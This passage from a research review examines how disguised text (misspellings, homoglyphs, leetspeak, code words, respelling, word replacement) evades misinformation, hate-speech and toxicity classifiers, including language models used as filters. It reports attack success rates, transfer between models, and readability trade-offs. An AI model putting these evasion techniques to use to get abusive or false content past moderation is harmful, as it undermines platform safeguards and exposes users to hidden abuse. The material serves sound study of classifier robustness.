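The attacks ranked in largely the same order on the new dataset. SememePSO, DeepWordBug and BAE had the lowest confusion rates, as they did on news, fact-checking and rumours. BERT-ATTACK had the highest BODEGA score against both victim classifiers, although Genetic changed more decisions. This is fairly good evidence that the ranking extends to other misinformation datasets, but weaker evidence about other kinds of text, because the new dataset covers a related task and the team used the same attack software.

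### Six new attacks

The six teams in the competition also built their own attacks, with no limit on queries, and all of them beat DeepWordBug on average. The next table gives the share of BERT's decisions that each team changed. For the last column, people compared 100 of each team's successful fact-checking texts with the originals. Those texts came from attacks on a third victim, a version of RoBERTa trained on camouflaged examples.

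| Team | What it changed | News | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours | COVID-19 | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | Words | 100% | 97% | 100% | 78% | 91% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | Words | 100% | 99% | 100% | 80% | 98% | 7% |
| TurQUaz | Characters and spaces | 84% | 68% | 100% | 38% | 96% | 62% |
| Palöri | Words | 96% | 97% | 98% | 45% | 96% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Words and characters | 86% | 47% | 73% | 37% | 82% | 96% |
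| SINAI | Characters (homoglyphs) | 27% | 43% | 97% | 14% | 47% | 99% |

OpenFact and TextTrojaners came close to an attack that works on everything, at least by the automatic measure. TextTrojaners used an average of 10,619 queries per rumour thread and 4,328 per news article. When Przybyła and colleagues later ran the TextTrojaners program with reduced settings and a limit of 50 queries, it changed 4% of BERT's decisions on rumours and none on news.

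The human check undermines these results further. OpenFact changed all of RoBERTa's decisions on fact-checking, but only 11% of the sampled texts kept their meaning. The OpenFact team, Lewoniewski and colleagues, reviewed some of their own edits and found that about half introduced false information, such as changing "professional athlete" to "professional maid". About another quarter reversed the original statement, as when "Grease did not have a soundtrack" became "Grease did include a soundtrack".

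That last edit turns a false claim into a true one. A classifier that changes its verdict from "refuted" to "supported" is then correct, but the confusion rate still includes the change as a successful attack. High rates on fact-checking can therefore be partly an artefact of the task. The human check covered only fact-checking, so the word-based attacks may have preserved the meaning better on other tasks.

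SINAI's character-level attack used homoglyphs, which kept the meaning almost perfectly. It changed 97% of BERT's decisions on fact-checking but only 14% on rumours. This goes against the first section's suggestion that character-level camouflage should transfer better than word-level camouflage, although that suggestion depended on the attack disguising words that the classifier relied on.

A fact-checking claim can depend on one word, whereas a thread contains many other clues. SINAI also changed very little of its successful news and rumour texts, whose character similarity to the originals rounds to 1.00. An attacker who disguised more words might do better on long texts.

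### An early test on hate speech

None of these five tasks is about offensive language. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) made an early comparison in that area in *All You Need is "Love"*. They rebuilt seven hate-speech detectors, all simple by current standards, and first tested how well the detectors performed when the dataset changed.

The detectors did much worse on datasets they weren't trained on. One trained on personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions had a macro-F1 of 0.86 on similar comments but between 0.24 and 0.50 on three sets of tweets. Another, trained on racist and sexist tweets, scored 0.83 on similar tweets but 0.14 on the Wikipedia comments. Four designs did about equally well when the researchers retrained them on each dataset, so the design was not the main problem.

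Part of the problem was that the datasets define hate differently. Four of five detectors labelled most offensive but non-hateful tweets as hate speech. A filter trained on the wrong kind of text may therefore miss even an undisguised post. To measure the effect of camouflage on a new dataset, researchers need to train the classifier on that dataset first.

Gröndahl and colleagues did this with one neural network, which they trained separately on three sets of tweets and then attacked. The figures are F1 scores for the hateful class:

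| Change to the hateful tweets | Hateful vs. all other tweets | Racist or sexist tweets | Tweets about refugees and Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Typing errors | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Leetspeak | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Spaces added inside words | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Spaces removed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 to 50 common words added | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.18 |

Removing spaces transferred perfectly because it turns any tweet into a single word that this word-based network doesn't recognize. Leetspeak worked almost as well for much the same reason.

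Adding common words lowered the network's score by 91% on one dataset and 16% on another. This attack depends on which words the training data associates with harmless text, and those differ between datasets. The network trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims had even learned to treat unknown words as a sign of harmless text, which probably also made it more vulnerable to word splitting.

These results fit what the first section suggested better than SINAI's do. Destroying every word in a post works on all three datasets because it leaves the classifier no other clues. If the hateful words stay intact, the change has to outweigh them, and how hard that is depends on the data.

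The researchers then combined two changes, removing all the spaces and adding the word "love". Every word-based detector fell to an F1 of 0.01 or less. Two detectors that read short sequences of characters fell less, from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. The combination also worked on Perspective, lowering the toxicity scores of nine insulting sentences from between 0.88 and 0.99 to between 0.15 and 0.37. But removing the spaces had already reduced the score of the network in the table to zero on all three datasets, so adding "love" could not lower it further. Rusert and colleagues later found much the same with newer classifiers.

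### Newer detectors of toxic comments

Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, ran twelve attacks on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, a similar language model. Three of their six datasets contain toxic comments, and on these they attacked only toxic texts that the classifier had caught. The limit was 500 queries per text. These are the success rates for seven of the attacks:

| Attack | Wikipedia discussions | Tweets | News-site comments |
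|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 82% | 83% | 98% |
| DeepWordBug | 79% | 76% | 99% |
| VIPER | 66% | 67% | 75% |
| BAE | 61% | 61% | 71% |
| Genetic | 45% | 13% | 80% |
| SememePSO | 31% | 35% | 62% |
| IGA | 0% | 54% | 64% |

TextFooler and DeepWordBug took the top two places on all three datasets. Every attack succeeded most often on the news-site comments, so here too an attack's rank was more stable than its success rate. Genetic's success rate ranged from 13% to 80%. IGA, another genetic search, failed completely on the Wikipedia discussions. It also failed on film reviews, and Asthana and colleagues found that it had particular trouble with very long texts.

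DeepWordBug's success is surprising because it ranked last or second to last on all four BODEGA tasks. Toxic comments may suit it, because one misspelling can hide the insult that a detector mainly relies on. But this can't be the whole explanation, because DeepWordBug also succeeded on 74% to 86% of the texts in the three sentiment datasets.

The software probably matters as well. Asthana and colleagues used the TextAttack library's version of DeepWordBug, which changed about 20% of the words in a text on average. BODEGA uses the OpenAttack library's version, which made far fewer changes to long texts. The researchers also ran TextBugger from both libraries. On film reviews, one version succeeded 79% of the time and the other 57%, but on the tweets they were only two points apart. A 20-point gap between two studies may therefore come from the code, even when both use the same name for the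 attack.

Chance may also cause such gaps. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) sets out a way to separate chance from the effect of the dataset, using hate speech written by language models. The design repeats earlier attacks on a new sample of the same texts, then tries them on texts from other language models. If an attack fails on the new sample, the original result may have been luck. If it fails only on the other models' texts, the attack probably depended on how the first texts were written.

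## Does camouflage that fools one model fool another?

Camouflaged text often fools a second classifier, though usually less often than it fools the one its author tested it on. This matters because someone can rarely try hundreds of versions on a platform's own filter, but they could try them on a similar model at home and post a version that fools it.

A test of model transfer takes text altered to fool one classifier and gives it, unchanged, to a second. Rusert and colleagues ran such a test on offensive tweets, and each machine-learning classifier detected, on average, at least 40% fewer of them after the attack.

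### Sixty-three classifiers

Yuan and colleagues compared 63 classifiers. Sixty of them came from pairing each of ten small networks with each of six ways of representing text. Some of the networks were convolutional, which detect short patterns of neighbouring words, and the others were LSTMs, which process a text in order. Four of the six representations used whole words and differed only in their initial word vectors, one used single characters, and one used both words and characters. The other three classifiers were BERT and two of its relatives, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

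The researchers trained the models on film reviews and, separately, on news items sorted by topic. They ran two word-replacement programs, PWWS and Genetic, on 1,000 texts per dataset. From the altered texts that fooled a model, they drew 500 and gave them to the other models without further changes. The transfer rate is the share of these texts that another model misclassifies. It includes texts that this other model would have misclassified even before they were altered.

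Some classifiers are easier to fool than others, so the researchers also measured transfer between two copies of the same model, trained from different random starting points. Suppose a model misclassifies 60% of the texts made against its copy and 45% of the texts made against a model with a different design. The difference in design has then lowered the attack's success rate by 15 percentage points. The table shows the average drop in percentage points when the two models differ in one respect.

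| What differs | News, PWWS | Reviews, PWWS | News, Genetic | Reviews, Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input units | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Word vectors | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Depth | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Input units mattered most in every column, probably because a word-based model has separate entries for "flaws" and "flaw" and may have learned different things about them, while a character-based model receives two almost identical strings. But the differences were large only with PWWS. Texts altered by Genetic worked nearly as well on a model with a different design as on a copy of the original model.

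Transfer also depends on the direction. With PWWS on news, texts made against LSTMs fooled the BERT family 19% of the time, while texts made against the BERT family fooled LSTMs 36% of the time. Texts made against other LSTMs fooled LSTMs even more often, 45% of the time, so the best model for an attacker to practise on is one of the same type as the target.

Przybyła and colleagues expect attacks on BERT to work on other classifiers built on it. The news results partly support this, since texts made against one member of the BERT family fooled members of that family 40% of the time. Classifiers built on exactly the same model might share more weaknesses than different members of the family do.

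Both programs replace whole words, so these results provide little evidence about misspellings. For character-level camouflage, a single preprocessing step can matter more than anything in the table. For example, VIPER's accented letters defeated RoBERTa but hardly affected a version of BERT that strips accents.

### Replacement rules that need no queries

Yuan and colleagues then looked for a small group of models whose weaknesses were typical of the whole pool. An attack on such a group, called an ensemble, uses the average of its members' scores. To choose the members, they gave each possible group S a value:

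f(S) = average over targets t of [ max over members s of ( min over attacks a of r(s, t, a) ) ]

Here r(s, t, a) is the share of texts made against model s with attack a that fool target t. Suppose one member's texts fool a target 40% of the time with PWWS and 30% with Genetic, and another's 50% and 20%. Their lower rates are 30% and 20%, and the group's score for that target is the higher of the two, 30%. A genetic search looked for the group with the highest average score. Using more than six models brought little further gain.

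The researchers used a six-model ensemble to extract general replacement rules. They tried every permitted synonym for every word in the training texts and recorded how much each replacement lowered the ensemble's score for the correct label and raised its scores for the wrong labels. A rule's strength is this effect averaged over all texts with the same label. To disguise a new text, a program applies the strongest matching rules first, until it has changed 30% of the words. The program needs the text's correct label but doesn't query the target model.

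The table compares the rules' success rates with those of the two programs that query the target for every text.

| Dataset and target | Rules, no queries | PWWS | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, all 63 models | 69% | 69% | 82% |
| News, BERT | 33% | 33% | 66% |
| Reviews, all 63 models | 88% | 92% | 96% |
| Reviews, BERT | 58% | 79% | 93% |

On news, the rules did as well as PWWS, which used about 176 queries per text. The rules were much less effective against BERT than against the pool as a whole, and on reviews they were less effective against BERT than PWWS was.

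Some of the rules seem to work on so many models because they exploit accidental patterns in the training data. One rule replaces "toilet" with "bathroom" in negative reviews. The published association scores suggest that "toilet" appeared only in negative training reviews and "bathroom" only in positive ones, so any model trained on those reviews could learn the same association. The researchers also built rules from such word counts alone, without using a model, and these succeeded on 79% of reviews and 40% of news items.

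The rules therefore transfer between models at least partly because the models share training data. There is little reason to expect them to transfer between datasets, since another set of reviews may not have the same quirk. When the researchers moved to a task about whether one sentence follows from another, they extracted new rules. These worked on 68% to 74% of texts against three models that had not been used to find them, about as well as TextFooler.

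Some of the swaps also damage the message. In one of three news items that fooled all 63 models, "Nortel Networks" became "Nortel Web", which readers would not recognize as the company's name.

### The rules on outside models

A harder test is a model that someone else trained on other data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, tried the rules on two commercial sentiment services and three language models, alongside an attack of their own. Theirs also uses an ensemble, but it tailors the changes to each text:

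1. It combines four local classifiers with several different sets of weights, so that different members dominate the score.
2. For each set, it replaces more words than its limit allows, then restores the least useful ones until it has changed no more than 15% of the text. It repeats this ten times.
3. It swaps a few of the new words for close synonyms and checks whether the text still scores badly. A version that works only with one exact wording is less likely to fool a different model.
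4. It submits the ten most promising versions to the target and counts a success if any of them works.

The success rates below are for news topics and Yelp business reviews. BERT is included for comparison because the researchers trained it themselves on each dataset.

| Target | Rules, news | *SEP-Attack*, news | Rules, Yelp | *SEP-Attack*, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 22% | 59% | 43% | 93% |
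| Llama 3 8B | 19% | 39% | 12% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 42% | 22% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16% | 32% | 15% | 64% |
| Google Cloud | | | 19% | 75% |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | 10% | 64% |

On Yelp, the rules lost 48% to 77% of their success when used against models other than the BERT model trained on that dataset. This fits the idea that they exploit accidental patterns in shared training data. On news, they lost much less, but they hadn't worked well on BERT to begin with.

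The newer attack kept about 70% of its success on Yelp and over half on news, so models from quite different developers share some weaknesses. However, the ten attempts raise its success rate, and a person posting a message would have to submit up to ten versions of it, which a platform might notice. The tests also cover only topic and sentiment classification, not moderation.

### Choosing words with a stand-in classifier

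Emmery and colleagues (2022), in *Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations*, worked under conditions closer to those of real moderation. They altered bullying messages without using the target classifier at any stage, reasoning that real posters have no access to it.

The researchers used six English collections, one each from Ask.fm, Formspring, MySpace and YouTube, and two of tweets. They trained a simple stand-in classifier on Formspring and the target classifiers on the other five collections combined. They used the stand-in to rank the words in each message by leaving out one at a time, as TextFooler does, and usually picked one to three to replace. A language model then suggested substitutes, producing up to five versions of each message. The researchers didn't filter these versions by whether they fooled the stand-in or the targets.

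The BERT target caught 54% of the original bullying messages, and the next table shows what share of the altered ones it caught. The second column gives the results when the researchers replaced the simple stand-in with a version of BERT trained on toxic comments. HateBERT is a version of BERT adapted to abusive language.

| Source of substitutes | Simple stand-in | BERT stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 42% | 36% |
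| HateBERT | 44% | 39% |

The target lost about a fifth of its detections even with the simple stand-in, and between 27% and 33% with the BERT stand-in. The BERT stand-in may have led to more suitable word choices because its design and training task were closer to the target's. An attacker who can guess what kind of model a platform uses would benefit in the same way.

Some of the altered messages were no longer bullying, so not every missed message was an error by the filter. The substitutes in the table came from a method that gives BERT a blurred version of the original word, which helps it find synonyms. Without any information about the original word, BERT could suggest the opposite, as when it changed "I don't get why people like u" to "I don't get why boys hate u".

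The experiment also says little about dataset transfer, even though it used so many collections. Ask.fm supplied nearly four-fifths of the bullying messages in the combined set, and Emmery and colleagues report the effect of the substitutions only for that set as a whole. (They also retrained classifiers on the altered messages, which is a matter of defence.)

### Does size protect?

The classifiers attacked in BODEGA included the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, a language model that Google released in 2024. The larger version classified unaltered text better than BERT on three of the four tasks. Przybyła and colleagues nevertheless conclude that newer, larger models are often easier to attack, by up to 27%.

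That figure comes from fact-checking. The best attack on the texts that each classifier had caught achieved a BODEGA score of 0.41 against BERT and 0.52 against the larger Gemma, a relative increase of 27%. The best scores also rose slightly on propaganda (0.50 to 0.53) and rumours (0.39 to 0.44), but fell on one-sided news (0.57 to 0.31).

Comparing only the best attacks hides a difference between techniques. These are the shares of caught texts that BERT-ATTACK, which replaces words, and DeepWordBug, which misspells them, got past each classifier:

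| Task | BERT-ATTACK: BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B | DeepWordBug: BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided news | 95% | 95% | 55% | 20% | 34% | 5% |
| Propaganda | 79% | 85% | 78% | 64% | 38% | 29% |
| Fact-checking | 62% | 76% | 80% | 27% | 8% | 3% |
| Rumours | 69% | 93% | 100% | 56% | 35% | 31% |

Misspellings worked much less well on the larger Gemma than on BERT in every task. Word replacement remained effective except on news. Even on fact-checking, where the 27% figure comes from, five of the eight programs got fewer texts past the larger Gemma than past BERT. The claim that larger models are easier to attack therefore applies mostly to BERT-ATTACK, although on rumours seven of the eight programs did better against Gemma.

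Size may not have caused these differences. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma with a less resource-intensive method than they used for BERT, and its original training data and tokenizer were different too. The two Gemmas' best scores differed by no more than 0.03 except on news. Altıntaş and colleagues likewise found that larger models were hardly better at handling altered spelling. Gemma's resistance to misspellings may therefore come more from its training text or tokenizer than from its size. Each classifier had also caught a somewhat different set of texts, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

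No published study appears to have run BODEGA's tasks against a current large model. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of over 99%, but the models attacked were a BiLSTM, BERT and RoBERTa. The TREPAT experiments used BODEGA's original four victim models. Liu and colleagues tested language models from 2024 or earlier, on different tasks. It's therefore unclear whether the models of late 2026 share Gemma's weakness to word replacement.

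### When the target changes or disappears

Researchers who attack a commercial classifier usually can't tell which version they are attacking. The best-documented case is Perspective, which Google's Jigsaw unit has offered free since 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 241 papers that used or studied it, including 83 that used it as a baseline for judging other detectors and 61 that used it to help evaluate language models.

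Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers or a list of changes. It announced updates only in a discussion group, and said it could not announce all of them there. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Pozzobon and others, who rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, which reduced the number labelled toxic by 49%.

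Nobody had disguised those prompts, yet the change was as large as the effect of many attacks. Rusert and colleagues' word replacements made Perspective miss 40% to 44% of the texts it had previously detected. The texts were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show how easily researchers could mistake an update for successful camouflage. Researchers can avoid the problem by scoring the original and altered texts at the same time, but they can't use that method to compare an attack from 2018 with one from 2022.

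Researchers choose their own thresholds for Perspective's score, which doesn't measure how severe a comment is or how many people would object to it. The same drop in score can therefore count as a successful attack in one study and a failure in another.

Przybyła and colleagues describe XARELLO, a program that attacks the same classifier repeatedly and learns which changes work. It then needs fewer queries for later attacks, but what it has learned might not help if the platform often updates its classifier.

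Perspective API will stop working after 31 December 2026, so nobody will be able to repeat the tests by Gröndahl, Rusert, Le and their colleagues that used it as a target. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, collected between May and August 2026. These scores provide a baseline for undisguised text, but after the shutdown Perspective won't be able to score newly camouflaged versions of those texts. The 77 datasets do not include *NoisyHate*, which contains human-written misspellings.

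Switching to another commercial service wouldn't solve the problem. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the model behind the single "latest" label in OpenAI's moderation service can change. They recommend models with public weights and clear version numbers, which other researchers can keep and attack again. Even then, two classifiers may be less independent than they look. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released, so camouflage that fools both may be exploiting what their training data have in common.

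## How much disguise can a message carry before readers lose it?

Most of the attacks described so far count as successful once the classifier gives the wrong answer. Someone posting in public also needs readers to get the message, and every extra change makes that harder. The popular name for language that tries to get past the classifier and still be understood is *algospeak*, which Merriam-Webster describes as coded, self-censored language that people use to get around content moderation, such as "seggs" for "sex" or "unalive" for "kill". Not all algospeak is malicious, since people also use it to discuss sensitive subjects that they fear a filter will block.

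Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) try to measure the trade-off in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. They point out that algospeak, unlike a traditional secret code, is supposed to hide a message only from the machine and not from other people. They expect detection and understanding both to fall as someone alters more of a message, and it matters which falls first.

### The readability threshold

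The researchers model understanding with a logistic curve, which has two parameters:

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Here d is the amount of alteration and U(d) is the share of readers who still understand the text. β is the amount of alteration at which half of readers understand, and α sets how steeply understanding falls around that point. If β is 3 altered words and α is 1.5, 95% of readers understand a text with one altered word, 50% understand it with three, and 5% understand it with five.

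Fillies and colleagues use the term "Majority Understandable Modulation", or readability threshold, for the point where most recipients stop understanding a message. This threshold, β, depends on what readers already know. A group that has used a code word for months can follow a more heavily disguised message than a newcomer can, so its β is higher.

A similar curve for the classifier gives a detection threshold, the level of disguise at which it flags only half of the texts. Camouflage works best when this threshold is lower than the readers' threshold, because between the two the classifier misses most texts and most readers still understand them.

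### Seven hundred disguised falsehoods

To estimate these thresholds, the researchers wrote 20 false sentences about COVID-19 and checked that GPT-4o classified each as misinformation. GPT-4o also picked the six words in each that most influenced its classification. A researcher then disguised these words in order of importance, at five levels from about 10% to 50% of the sentence, which the paper treats as roughly one to five altered words. Repeating this with seven techniques gave 20 × 5 × 7 = 700 texts.

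Seven language models then served as detectors, judging whether each text contained misinformation. The same models also stood in for readers by trying to restore the original words. A restoration counted as successful if it was more than 95% similar to the original.

The table shows the thresholds for GPT-4o-mini, in altered words. The examples for "mask" are invented.

| Technique | Example | Detection threshold | Readability threshold |
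|---|---|---|---|
| Code word | umbrella | 2.7 | 0.85 |
| Emoji | 😷 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Respelled as another known word | musk | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Abbreviation | msk | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Paraphrase | face covering | 4.4 | 0.76 |
| Spelled by sound | mahsk | 5.2 | Not reached |
| Unfamiliar spelling | m4sk | Not reached | Not reached |

Code words hid the falsehoods best. With four code words in a text, GPT-4o-mini missed 80% of the falsehoods. But even with a single code word, it could restore the original in only 40% of cases. With unfamiliar spellings, by contrast, the model restored most of the words at every level of disguise and still flagged over 80% of the texts at the highest level.

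Fillies and colleagues explain that substitutions such as "3" for "e" are so well established that language models recognize them. That fits the BODEGA results, where misspellings were much less effective against the larger Gemma model than against BERT.

Respelling a word as another known word is the only technique with both thresholds inside the tested range and the detection threshold first. The researchers suggest that a malicious poster would want to maximize U(d) × (1 − D(d)), where D(d) is the share of texts the filter flags. If understanding and detection are independent, this is the share of texts that readers understand and the filter misses. The next table applies the formula to the published curves for GPT-4o-mini:

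| Technique | Altered words | Flagged | Restored | Restored and missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code word | 1 | 93% | 30% | 2% |
| Code word | 3 | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Code word | 5 | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Respelled as another word | 1 | 99% | 77% | 1% |
| Respelled as another word | 3 | 83% | 63% | 11% |
| Respelled as another word | 5 | 25% | 47% | 35% |

The technique that hides a message best is almost useless by this measure because readers can understand hardly anything. Respelling does better, but even with five words altered, only about a third of the texts would both evade the filter and remain readable.

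### The other six models

Code words had the lowest detection threshold of the seven techniques for every model. The models disagreed much more about respelled words:

| Model | Code words: detection | Code words: readability | Respelled words: detection | Respelled words: readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 3.3 | Not reached |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 | Not reached |
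| GPT-4o | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.7 | Not reached |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.7 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 2.2 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| Ministral 8B | 2.6 | 0.5 | Not reached | 0.8 |

For Claude, Grok and GPT-4o, respelling got most texts past the detector, and the same model could still restore most of the originals. Qwen, Llama and Ministral failed to restore most texts after just one word was respelled. Fillies and colleagues conclude that the technique generally matters more than the model, which is true for code words but not for respelling. Some spelling tricks stay readable but fail against filters, as "m4sk" did on GPT-4o-mini, but "musk" on GPT-4o did not follow this pattern.

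### How far to trust the thresholds

The biggest weakness is that the readers are language models, and in each comparison above the same model is both reader and filter. These experiments can show that a model sometimes restores a text it fails to flag, but not how much better people can read disguised text than a machine can.

The test of understanding is also too strict. GPT-4o-mini's readability threshold for paraphrases is 0.76, which would mean that a single paraphrase is enough to lose most readers, even though "face covering" is easy to understand. A model that restores it as "face mask" has recovered the meaning but may fail the test because the original word was "mask". The low threshold for code words is more plausible, since "umbrella" gives a reader few clues, although people can often get the gist of a sentence without identifying every word. BODEGA's similarity scores have a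 related problem, because they also measure how closely texts match rather than whether a reader understands the message.

Some of the curves fit badly. A flat line would better fit GPT-4o-mini's results for reading unfamiliar and sound-based spellings. The published threshold for both is 6.0, which is beyond the range tested and looks like a limit in the fitting software, so the tables here give it as "not reached". The same goes for the value of 5.1 that recurs in the detection results. Even the curve for respelled words, which the researchers rate as a moderate fit, predicts that the model would restore only 83% of texts with no altered words. The difference between its thresholds of 4.2 and 4.6 is too small to rely on.

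One published table gives GPT-4o-mini's detection threshold for code words as 2.7, and another gives it as 3.7. The lower figure is more plausible because its curve predicts that the model would miss 87% of texts with four code words, close to the reported 80%. Moving the same curve to 3.7 lowers the prediction to 61%. Ministral and Qwen also have readability thresholds that match to four decimal places for five of the seven techniques, which is surprising for models from different companies.

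All 700 texts were false, so a model that labeled any strange-looking text as misinformation would have seemed very good at detecting disguised misinformation. This may have happened with emojis, for which Claude's detection threshold was beyond the tested range even though its readability threshold was only 2.7. Adding true sentences with the same disguises would show whether the models recognized the claims or just flagged any text with emojis.

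The researchers call the study a proof of concept. It covers one topic in English, and its single set of 20 sentences can't show whether the thresholds would be similar for insults. A researcher wrote the disguises for the experiment, whereas Le and colleagues collected theirs from real comments. All seven models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may be better at both tasks.

### What people can read

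Experiments suggest that people can easily read many spelling tricks. *Breaking the boundaries* describes one in which people recognized "MATERIAL" faster after a brief flash of "M4T3R14L" than after a comparison string. Accents also interfere little with reading. In *Rëâdīńg wõrdš wîth ōrńåmêńtš*, people identified letters slightly less accurately in "ãmîgô" than in the Spanish word "amigo", but no more slowly.

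But the number of changed letters poorly predicts whether a word is readable. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) collected about 30,000 judgments from people who compared two disguised versions of a word without seeing the original. The researchers' program initially replaced about half of the letters with look-alikes, yet roughly two-thirds of the versions with a clear verdict were legible. A simple statistical model given only the number of changed letters and the closeness of the look-alikes matched the researchers' own judgments just 57% of the time. The position of the changes and the particular symbols matter too. Fillies and colleagues count altered words, so "m4sk" and a version with four obscure symbols would each count as one.

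In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) report the largest of these tests on whole messages. They used visual cues such as bold type and highlighting to hide abusive phrases in harmless text. First, 120 people compared 108 styles. Then 250 others read texts in the 21 most readable styles on their phones, said whether they recognized any harmful content, and typed what they found.

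| | Lowest style | Highest style | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who reported full recognition | 74% | 94% | 83% |
| Recognition after researchers checked the answers | 72% | 92% | 80% |

People's reports of how much they recognized did not always match what they typed. Some who reported full recognition had typed only a few offensive words, while others who reported partial recognition had typed the entire phrase. Guessing explains little of the result, because in two separate surveys, people who saw only harmless text wrongly reported harmful content about 3% of the time.

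Even so, 80% is probably higher than it would be on a real platform. The participants knew they were looking for harmful language, and someone scrolling through reviews would pay less attention. The researchers had also dropped the 87 least readable styles. About one reader in five still missed the message, so other people may not be able to read a disguise that looks obvious to its maker. These rates apply to visual cues, though, and can't be used to correct the thresholds for code words or respelling.

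### Readers who know the code

How well people understand code words depends heavily on who is reading. *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested 100 slang expressions used by children. Users aged 11 to 14 understood 98% of them, professional moderators 72% and parents 68%. Four language models scored between 58% and 68%. The groups were small, with only 12 moderators, and the study marked the models against children's interpretations. The expressions were also ordinary slang, not necessarily invented to fool a filter. The gap still shows why a single readability threshold can't apply to everyone.

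Language models can be much better readers than outsiders. Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, chose 100 particularly obscure messages from chats related to cybercrime. They asked three graduate students and two language models to explain them. The table shows how many explanations were fully correct, averaged over the students, with the better of the two models:

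| Information available | Students | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Message only | 2.7 | 37 |
| 20 messages before and after | 5.3 | 58 |
| Full chat history and outside resources | 62.7 | Not tested |

If Fillies and colleagues' models have a similar advantage, their thresholds could overstate how much established slang an ordinary reader would follow. The students' final score calls for some caution because they could use a language model for help, and because the same three students later agreed on the reference answers, which an expert reviewed. But their low scores without help show how little a newcomer may understand. In one message, "djs" meant David Jones, an Australian department store, and the model missed this too.

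With distorted images of text, people have the advantage instead of models. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) reports that models that process images often fail to read words that have been cut up or overlapped, although people still can. A model's performance can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well people can read a message, depending on the disguise.

Repeated use makes code words easier to understand. In *IYKYK* (2025), a study of slang from extremist forums, language models correctly defined 90% of one community's terms when they saw ten examples of each in use, compared with 45% without examples. Regular readers presumably learn similarly, so they should be able to understand a code word under heavier disguise as it spreads. But a filter can learn from the same examples, and many code words never become common. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a study of Chinese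 online reviews, 111 of 184 different coded expressions appeared only once, and even the human annotators found some expressions difficult.

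## Do the same techniques work in other languages and scripts?

Some techniques work in other languages and scripts, but the writing system determines which ones are possible. A Korean writer can alter one letter inside a syllable block, a Chinese writer can often choose among dozens of characters with the same pronunciation, and an Arabic writer can leave off the dots that tell letters apart. English has few dotted letters and far fewer words that sound alike than Chinese.

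### Korean: changes inside the syllable

Korean script groups its letters into square blocks, one per syllable. The block 한 (han) contains ㅎ (h), ㅏ (a) and ㄴ (n), but computers usually store it as a single character. Changing one letter therefore gives the tokenizer a different character, while a reader sees almost the same syllable.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, sorted ways of disguising Korean text into five classes with 17 rules. They based the rules on disguised reviews from sites such as Google Maps, Agoda and Booking.com. One sample phrase means roughly "only Koreans can recognise", so some reviewers may have been hiding complaints from hosts who use translation software rather than from moderators.

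| Class | Example | Meaning | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 여러분 → 열어분 | everyone | 0.27 |
| Appearance | 멍멍이 → 댕댕이 | doggy | 0.29 |
| Transliteration | 망했어요 → mang했어요 | it's ruined | 0.29 |
| Spacing and syllable order | 외국여행 → 외여국행 | trip abroad | 0.35 |
| Inserted symbols or emoji | 돈을 쓰는 → 돈을 °♡ 쓰는 | spending money | 0.36 |

The two spellings of "everyone" sound the same. The appearance class also includes rotation, such as replacing 눈물 ("tears") with 룸곡, which looks like 눈물 upside down. Transliteration can also go through another language. For example, a writer can translate a phrase into English as "don't go" and spell the sound in Korean letters as 돈트 고.

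The researchers used these rules to build a dataset called KOTOX. They started with 7,555 pairs of neutral and toxic sentences from an older Korean dataset, in which a language model had written the toxic versions. After manual checks and further filtering, 2,294 pairs remained. A program then disguised both sentences in each pair three times, once with two rules, once with three and once with four, which produced 6,882 disguised pairs. Because the neutral sentences are disguised too, a detector can't do well by flagging everything that looks strange.

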